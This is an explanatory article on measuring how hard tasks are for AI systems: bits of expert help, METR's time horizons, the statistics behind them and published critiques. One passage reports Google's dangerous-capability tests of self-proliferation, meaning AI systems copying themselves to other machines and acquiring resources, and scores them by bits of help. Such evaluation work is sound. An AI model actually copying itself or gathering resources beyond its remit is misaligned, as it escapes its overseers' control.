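The calculation of a task's difficulty uses no trained model's results, so the measure is independent of AI systems in that sense. It still depends on choices about which rules to count and how to weigh them. Boopathy and colleagues treat all rules as equally likely, but what that means depends on how one describes the rules. For example, a random square with sides of up to one metre can be described by its side length or its area, and neither description is more neutral. If every length is equally likely, half of the squares have sides under 50 centimetres, and learning that a square is one of them gives 1 bit of information. If every area is equally likely, only a quarter of the squares have sides that short, and learning the same fact gives 2 bits.

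The limit on smoothness matters even more. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that it critically affects the result and that they aimed to capture general trends, not precise values. The choice of a space of rules affects this measure much as the choice of programming language affects Kolmogorov complexity, but here no invariance theorem bounds the effect.

A language model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 10^12 bits, so it could not store 10^41 bits of assumptions. It doesn't need to, because a short description can exclude nearly all possible rules at once. For example, picking out one string of a million alternating ones and zeros from all strings of that length takes a million bits, but a short program can print it. Most of the 10^41 bits serve to exclude rules that no practical learning method would produce. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that a simple linear classifier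 supplies 2.06 × 10^41 bits on ImageNet and that the best model they list supplies 2.46 × 10^41, only 19% more.

Researchers can calculate the measure before any system reaches the target error, which is an advantage over usable information. They need only a dataset, the target error and estimates of the data's dimensions and the gap between classes. But the result is one number for a whole dataset, and it's unclear what the dimensions or the gap would be for a task such as repairing a software bug.

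### Bits of human help

A hint can supply missing information. Suppose an AI system fails a task in all of 100 attempts, but succeeds half the time once someone tells it which of 1,024 equally plausible methods to use. That hint supplies 10 bits of information. If the system picked a method at random, its average success rate would be at least 1 in 2,048, which is too low for 100 attempts to reveal reliably. If a second system also fails all 100 attempts but needs a 20-bit hint to succeed half the time, the corresponding rate is about 1 in two million. The first system is therefore much closer to success, even though both have the same score.

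Ordinary written hints are harder to measure, because people can word the same hint at many lengths and finding the shortest one that works takes a lot of trial and error. In a 2024 study of dangerous capabilities, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the expert choose among the system's own suggestions instead. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain the method. At each step the AI system proposes several continuations, ranked from the most to the least probable according to the system itself. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking number i costs

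log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits

so the first continuation costs 1 bit, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the sixteenth 8.1. The formula comes from giving position i a prior probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1 over an endless list. If the expert picks the first, third and second continuations in a three-step task, the help totals 7.2 bits. The estimated chance of unaided success is 2^−7.2, or 1 in 144.

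Google's tests of self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, show how measuring help in bits gives partial credit. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all failed each of ten challenges when they worked unaided from start to finish. To complete all the tasks, they needed 13,026, 12,462 and 11,046 bits of help respectively. They passed 16, 22 and 25 of the 45 intermediate milestones, which ranks them in the same order. The two rankings agree partly because the method used expert help where a system had failed a milestone.

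Højmark and colleagues checked the estimates on ten easier tasks, where they could measure success rates directly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The estimates were nearly always too low and had little correlation with the true rates. The easiest task was to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result, for eight milestones in all. The system succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. Even if the expert always picks the top continuation, eight steps count as 8 bits, which gives an estimate of 2^−8, or 1 in 256. On the hardest task the system succeeded 3% of the time and the estimate was 0.8%, so the method ranked the hardest task as easier than the easiest one.

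Rescaling the totals cannot fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a trivial extra step, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit while barely changing the chance of success. With enough of these steps, an easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so no formula can convert total bits into success rates. A more promising fix is to calculate the bits for each step from the share of possible continuations that make progress. If 15 out of 16 do, the step should add about 0.09 bits, not 1.

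### Milestones and missing instructions

Phuong and colleagues also estimated small chances of success by dividing a task into milestones, starting the system at each one and multiplying the success rates. Højmark and colleagues tested this method on ten tasks. The estimates were accurate for nine of them when the system had to pass every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten, because systems found routes that skipped milestones.

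Failure at every milestone is still useful evidence, but what it implies depends on whether the system loses its progress when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through a task with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. It calculates how many further attempts the system could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the number is at least 169 if each failure sends the system back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that there is no other route to completing the task and that the system does no better in real use than in the test.

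A 2026 proposal would again use human help as a measure of difficulty. It would track several features of each task, including the number of bits a person supplies while working with an AI system. Such help can make a large difference. In Scale Labs' *HIL-BENCH*, a benchmark of coding tasks with information deliberately missing, leading AI systems solve 75–89% of the tasks when they have all the information, but only 4–24% when they must notice for themselves that something is missing. The benchmark reports success rates rather than bits, but its results also suggest that counting hints can understate difficulty, because an expert who volunteers a hint saves the system from having to notice that it needs one.

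Evaluators can count bits of help even when a system fails every unaided attempt, which makes the measure attractive for forecasting. But the system must be good enough to make useful suggestions. If none of its 16 continuations makes progress, the run fails and the estimated chance of success is zero, which corresponds to an infinite number of bits, so Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of their averages. The measure also needs an expert who can recognise progress. Before July 2026, no expert could have reliably picked out the suggestions that led towards a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

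## Human completion time and how it is measured

Timing people on a task is simpler than counting bits of help, and it doesn't involve an AI system. The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems and calculates each system's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the system succeeds on half the tasks.

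AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A system with a two-hour horizon therefore usually spends less than two hours on a task that takes people two hours.

### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST has 97 of the tasks, mostly in software, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, each set at eight hours. The researchers wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour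 task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

METR calls a timed human attempt at a task a baseline, and the person who makes it a baseliner. Baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. For the original paper, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, with about five attempts per task, of which three or four succeeded.

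METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 9, or about 3.8 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.7 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. One of the paper's main authors estimates, in a note for METR on the limits of the method, that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

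The RE-Bench tasks need a different procedure because a solver can always improve the result a little more. Kwa and colleagues set the human time at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Some tasks have no successful baseline, either because nobody attempted them or because everyone who did failed. For these tasks, a METR researcher estimates the human time, sometimes with an expert's advice. In Time Horizon 1.1, the set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, 29% have no usable baseline. The share is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had human baselines for only five of 31.

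### From human time to a horizon

METR's model of success is close to Rasch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability:

log-odds of success = β × (log horizon − log human time)

Each system has its own slope, β, which sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task difficulties come from the human baselines rather than from solvers' successes and failures.

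Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the length of the task doubles. Its log-odds are 0 on a 60-minute task, which is a 50% chance of success. They are −0.6 (35%) on a two-hour task, −1.2 (23%) on a four-hour task, and 0.6 (65%) on a 30-minute task.

The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. To gain that much, the task has to halve in length 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times, and 60 minutes halved 2.3 times is about 12 minutes. For any success rate p, the formula is

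horizon at p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β is the loss of log-odds per unit of natural logarithm. A loss of 0.6 per doubling makes β about 0.87. The slope in this example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. The note on limitations estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system would never reach 99%. The 80% horizon is more reliable, but it still depends on results at other task lengths. METR fits only two numbers per system, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

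To find those two numbers, METR has each system attempt each task six to eight times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then chooses the horizon and slope that make the observed results most probable. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore counts a quarter as much as a task that is alone in its family. To estimate the margin of error, METR repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

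A model's 50% chance of success at its time horizon is an average over tasks, and its success rate can vary greatly from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

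Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons for leading systems released since 2019. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Time Horizon 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong systems less uncertain. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The new tasks also lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this change in the trend mainly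 to a slightly different mix of tasks.

AI systems soon came close to the limit of this set too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so the set provides little evidence of the task length at which such a system's success rate falls to 50%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

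METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days). This estimate, the 131 days and the original 207 days come from different tasks and periods, so changes in the tasks may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

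### Newcomers and people who know the project

Human completion time depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners are new to the project, whereas most professionals know the code they work on. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

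METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. If maintainers were faster than newcomers by the same ratio elsewhere as on METR's own software, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's work. The ratio probably varies a lot, though, because some tasks require much more background knowledge than others.

The trend can also depend on whose times are measured. Suppose a newcomer needs 30 minutes to learn how a project works and is then as fast as a maintainer. A 10-minute repair takes the newcomer 40 minutes, and an eight-hour repair takes 8.5 hours. If an AI system progresses from the first repair to the second, its horizon doubles 5.6 times in maintainers' time but only 3.7 times in newcomers' time. The doubling time is therefore a third shorter in maintainers' time.

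As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates are meant to represent people who know the code well. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for systems from the same period on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates may understate how long contractors would take, especially on the easier tasks, which may explain the difference.

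Completion time depends on skill as well as familiarity. According to the note on limitations, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, so using them to set the baselines would shorten the human time for every task and the horizon of every AI system.

### Dropped failures

People often failed METR's longer tasks. In the original paper, 286 of the 558 human baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded (51%), compared with 236 of 249 (95%) on tasks that take up to 30 seconds.

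Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in three and five hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR's method rates the task at 3.9 hours, the geometric mean of 3 and 5, although half of the people would have needed more than eight hours or could not do it at all. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which counts those patients as having survived for at least the length of the trial. Survival analysis would similarly treat each failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the person spent on it.

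METR excluded failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports the more specific concern that participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. If someone gives up after an hour because the pay isn't worth it, we learn little about whether the task takes three hours or ten.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the discussion site LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons rise because counting these attempts lengthens the tasks' human times, while the AI systems' successes stay the same.

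*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also uses the failures to argue for comparing AI systems with the success rates of the baseliners, even though that data is imperfect. METR finds the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. It applies the same thresholds at every task length, but people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. An AI system that completes half of a set of ten-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about ten hours by METR's method. If skilled people also complete only half of them, the system has matched human reliability on those tasks. METR would presumably reply that bored or underpaid baseliners set too low a standard.

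### Few attempts and rough estimates

People with similar experience can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR compared baselines of the same task and concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true human time. A six-hour task could easily appear to take two hours or 18. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the error. Under METR's model of the errors, 80% of such averages fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true time.

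Researchers' estimates are less accurate than even a single baseline. METR compared the two for tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the baseline. This comparison may overstate the estimates' accuracy, because they can be checked this way only for tasks that someone finished.

Random errors in time estimates can fill the top of the scale with overestimated tasks instead of cancelling out. Suppose 20 tasks each take eight hours, but ten are estimated at 16 hours and the other ten at four. If few tasks truly take 16 hours, most of the tasks at the top of the scale will be overestimated, and an AI system that completes them will get credit for 16-hour work.

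METR tried two corrections. The first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced recent systems' horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some remained above eight hours, so the long horizons don't depend on a few greatly exaggerated times. The second added more random error to the human times, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for leading systems.

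### The choice of curve

The logistic curve implies that a strong system will almost never fail a very short task, but in practice AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. These failures would be extremely improbable on a steep curve, so fitting produces a shallower one. The shallower curve also falls slowly on long tasks, where there is little data to correct it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

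METR showed that improving a model's record can lower its 50% time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results. The 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. METR compared the approaches by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted better than one with a separate slope for each, which suggests that the extra slopes mostly fit noise. All the logistic versions assume that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails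 between about two and 30 minutes.

METR also found that its software had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty in March 2026 reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and when METR excluded them, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at the kind of optimisation RE-Bench requires. METR considers task selection the biggest source of uncertainty and thinks it often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

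### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. If the baseliners were unusually slow or fast, creating a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

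If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the time between doublings is unchanged. An error that affects only long tasks has a limited effect on a long trend. An increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings, and a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size in the 110-minute figure would change the number of doublings by about 10%.

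Errors in estimated task length affect recent trends more. The best public system had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and growing from there to 27 hours takes fewer than five doublings. An error of the same size at the top of that range would change the number of doublings by a quarter. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this concern about the older set of tasks. Most of the longer tasks had no baselines, so if METR consistently overestimated or underestimated their lengths, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

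ErnestScribbler identified another possible bias and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. This would understate the horizons of the best AI systems more than those of older systems, so true progress would be faster than the chart suggests.

### Tasks that no one has finished

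Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in METR's original paper, getting two successes per task would cost about twice as much.

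If no one has finished a task, we can at best set a lower limit on how long it takes a human. Mathematicians had worked on the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years before Claude Fable found its counterexample, but this does not make it an 87-year task. Nobody knows how long a skilled person would have needed to find the same formulas, and a fair test is impossible now that the answer is public.

Cotra doubts that human completion time remains a meaningful measure of difficulty for tasks that take several weeks. People cannot usefully share an hour-long search for one bug, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide most projects of a month or more into parts and work on them at the same time. METR already excludes the extreme case by counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many long software projects may be partly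 like that. Cunningham has proposed measuring the calendar time that a large team would need instead. A project made of 20 independent two-day pieces would then count as two days of work, while a proof that one mathematician must think through for a year would still count as a year. However, timing large teams on many tasks would be too expensive, so this measure would depend even more on estimates.

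Baselines also require people who will work without AI, and skilled people are increasingly unwilling to do so. If they used AI, their completion times would depend on which system they had. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and nobody worked without AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If METR had used these times as baselines, the same work would have counted as an eight-hour task with one model and a 4.4-hour task with the other. Human time would then fall whenever a better model came out, just as a failure rate does.

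## Whether human time predicts what AI systems find hard

An accurate human time helps a forecaster only if AI systems tend to fail the tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues found this pattern in METR's data when they compared the logarithm of each task's human time with the average success rate of AI systems on that task. The R² was 0.83, meaning that a straight-line relation with the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in success rates. This seems to leave little for other features of the tasks to explain. Critics reply that the figure depends heavily on how METR chose its tasks.

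### One trend or three clusters

The three collections in METR's original set contain tasks of very different lengths, from a few seconds to the eight-hour research tasks of RE-Bench. AI systems usually pass the very short tasks and often fail the very long ones. Two distant clusters are enough to produce a high R², even if human time predicts nothing within either. A reader who reanalysed the data therefore calculated R² for each collection separately, and got 0.27 for the very short tasks, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. The HCAST figure fell to 0.41 without the 21 tasks whose human time was only estimated.

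One of the paper's authors replied that a narrower range of task lengths automatically lowers R². If every task took 47 minutes, human time could not explain any differences between them, and R² would be zero. RE-Bench is close to that case. The researchers wrote the very short tasks partly to widen the range so that a real trend would show up.

A wider range of task lengths raises R² even when the relation between human time and difficulty stays the same. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, and everything else about a task adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of two units. If the tasks are spread evenly over 16 doublings, roughly from one second to 18 hours, R² is 0.84. If they are spread evenly over only four doublings, R² is 0.25.

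The slope is a better test than R² because a narrower range of human times makes the slope less certain but doesn't systematically shrink it. When another reader removed the very short tasks and refitted the line, R² fell to 0.51. The average success rate still dropped by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 points for the full set, so pooling alone doesn't explain the trend.

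Even if this reply is right, long tasks may differ from short ones in kind as well as length. One commenter gave the example of a script that converts data from one format to another. Adding many more fields could quadruple the time a person needs but barely change an AI system's chance of success. If METR's long tasks take longer mainly because they need more debugging and experimenting, human time predicts success in this set but might not in a set of long, repetitive tasks.

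METR (2026) accepts that tasks vary in topic and messiness as well as length, and that the types of task common at a given length strongly influence the results. This is a bigger problem when there are few tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks with estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range through which the leading systems' horizons passed in 2025. A few unusual tasks in that range could noticeably change the measured progress for that year.

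### What "ten times longer" means

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ of human time)

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several simpler curves joined together. It can never decrease, so longer tasks cannot be easier on average. All 26 systems share the same f and β, so f gives a single conversion from human time to difficulty for AI systems.

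Their second model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ of human time) + family effect + task effect

This model comes from item response theory (IRT), the branch of statistics that includes Rasch's model and estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of successes and failures. The family effect allows a group of related tasks to be harder or easier than expected from their lengths, and the task effect does the same for a single task.

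In both models, f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat region still vary in difficulty, but human time is a poor predictor of which are harder.

Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units of log-odds per doubling inside the flat region and by 0.6 outside it. System A has a horizon of three minutes, system B of 30 minutes and system C of five hours. Each horizon is ten times the one before, or 3.3 doublings, so B's ability is 0.33 units above A's and C's is 2 units above B's. On 30-minute tasks, A succeeds 42% of the time, B 50% and C 88%. The steps from A to B and from B to C look equally large on METR's chart, but the first adds much less ability. Nguyen and Fithian conclude from the actual data that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

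To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, they split the 79 task families into five groups, predicted the results in each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both models scored better than METR's straight line on all 12, though the advantage came largely from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the new horizons for these systems fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the two curves nearly coincide, so the flat region gives little reason to doubt recent horizons.

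It does change what METR's chart measures. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second model to fit the chart, and the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their own estimates of the horizons matched less well. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures the length of tasks that systems can complete. This matters little to someone who wants to know whether progress is steady, but someone who reads "15 minutes" on the chart and pictures 15-minute tasks may be misled.

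The analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real software work and that an hour of human time means the same thing in every task. It also stops at about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the straight line should continue beyond that, and f could be flat again, or steeper, for tasks that take weeks.

### A constant risk of failure

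Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has proposed a simple reason why AI systems fail longer tasks more often. Suppose a system has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counting in human time. To complete a two-hour task, it must get through the first hour and then the second. If its chance of getting through an hour is 50%, its chance of getting through two is 25%. In general,

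chance of success = 0.5^(human time / horizon)

Ord's account is a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the chance of failure per unit of time. The same formula describes radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. The model has only one number per system, whereas METR's curve has a horizon and a slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that Ord's account implies an exponential curve rather than a logistic one.

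The two curves give very different predictions for long tasks. For a system with a one-hour horizon, and a loss of 0.6 units of log-odds per doubling in METR's curve, the chances of success are:

| Human time | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

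Comparing the 80% horizon with the 50% horizon tests Ord's formula, which assumes a constant hazard. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. Real success rates therefore start to fall earlier than the formula predicts, and then fall more slowly.

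Differences between tasks could produce that pattern. Suppose a system has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks, 25% on four-hour tasks and 12.5% on eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave the same 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four hours. The average falls more slowly in the mixed case because the system still completes some of the easier tasks at lengths where it fails nearly all the harder ones.

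Repeated attempts show that tasks of similar human length can differ greatly in how hard they are for the same AI system. On about two-thirds of the tasks with lengths near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed every attempt or failed every one. Under a constant hazard, it would have between a 40% and a 63% chance of success on tasks of those lengths, and six attempts at one task would all have the same result only about 3% to 7% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all 26 systems. If attempts were independent and human time gave the right chance of success, all the attempts in a set would have the same result in about 60% of sets, but they did in 83%.

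Chance errors during a task therefore explain only part of the failures. The particular task also matters a lot, since two tasks of equal length can have very different hazards. A weaker version of Ord's account remains plausible, in which each combination of system and task has its own hazard and longer tasks are harder because they contain more steps that can go wrong. But human time gives only a task's length, so predicting failure under this version would also require knowing the task's hazard.

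### What explains the exceptions

Kwa and colleagues tested whether other features of a task help predict AI success once human time is taken into account. They rated their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to be more common in real work than in benchmarks, such as an environment that changes while the solver is working. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than the human times predicted. However, their success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness lowered success rates more than it slowed their improvement.

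A later analysis looked for more specific causes and found almost none. It measured how far the success rate of four recent systems (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) on each HCAST and RE-Bench task was above or below the rate that METR's curve predicted. GPT-5.4 then rated every task on about 25 features, including whether the solver could check its own score with little effort, whether the task needed new ideas, whether it resembled what the systems were trained on, and whether a team could finish it faster than one person.

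The three features that seemed most likely to matter, chosen before the full analysis, had small effects, and one pointed in the wrong direction. Of all the features tested, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures. Systems did somewhat better than predicted when they could solve the task by combining approaches they had already learned.

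This null result is weak evidence that human time alone is enough to predict what AI systems find hard. The ratings were mostly yes or no, the human times contain errors, and GPT-5.4 judged the tasks without seeing a worked solution. The author still believes that current systems are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that it matters whether a task resembles their training and whether a solution can be improved in small steps.

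METR's tasks in this set are also too uniform to show whether subject matter or checkability affects difficulty. Most are software work, and a program can grade every one. A feature that hardly varies within a set cannot explain much of the variation in its results, just as human time explains almost nothing within RE-Bench. Testing for these effects requires comparing METR's tasks with other kinds of work.

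### Mathematics, video and driving

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across nine existing benchmarks. On mathematics contests, difficult science questions and competitive programming, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, much like those on METR's own software tasks. On benchmarks where an agent operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

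Because of these gaps, human time alone is not enough to predict how hard tasks from different domains are for an AI system. A system with a 100-minute horizon in programming and a two-minute horizon in operating a computer is equally likely to complete a 100-minute programming task and a two-minute computer-operation task. A forecaster who also knows a task's domain can still use human time, provided that the ratio between the domains' horizons stays roughly constant. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

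Many of the human times behind this comparison are rough. One researcher used the exam's time limit and his own experience of taking it to estimate how long the contest questions take. When a benchmark published only an overall score, METR could not measure how quickly success fell as tasks got longer, so it assumed the average slope from its own tasks. METR could still estimate a horizon for those benchmarks, but the results cannot show whether human time predicts AI success within them.

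Where METR had results for tasks of different lengths, how well human time predicted AI performance varied a great deal between benchmarks. The relation was strongest for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, though METR suspects that its hard problems are harder in ways other than length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written to be hard for non-specialists, human time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures well but predicted those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. Once a system answers nearly everything correctly, its few failures may come from faulty questions or other causes unrelated to length.

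For questions about videos, there was almost no relation between human time and AI success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would reach 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, a figure of very little use for judging what the system can do. To check whether the decline was slow because long videos contain more irrelevant material, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to watch. Each doubling of the relevant material lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

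This was an indirect test of human time, because it used video length, and people can skip through a video to answer a question about it. The result still fits the idea behind Ord's model, that longer tasks are harder because they have more steps. METR suggests that a question about a long video needs about as many steps as one about a short video. If so, the video's length should have little effect on difficulty.

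### Operating a computer

METR was especially unsure about computer use because it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks take people longer. *OSWorld 2.0* allows a rough check of that assumption. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, around 48 times as long as those in the first version of OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised set of the older tasks and completed 20.6% of the new ones. Its log-odds of success therefore fell by 3.0 over 5.6 doublings of human time, or about 0.53 per doubling, which is close to the 0.6 METR assumed.

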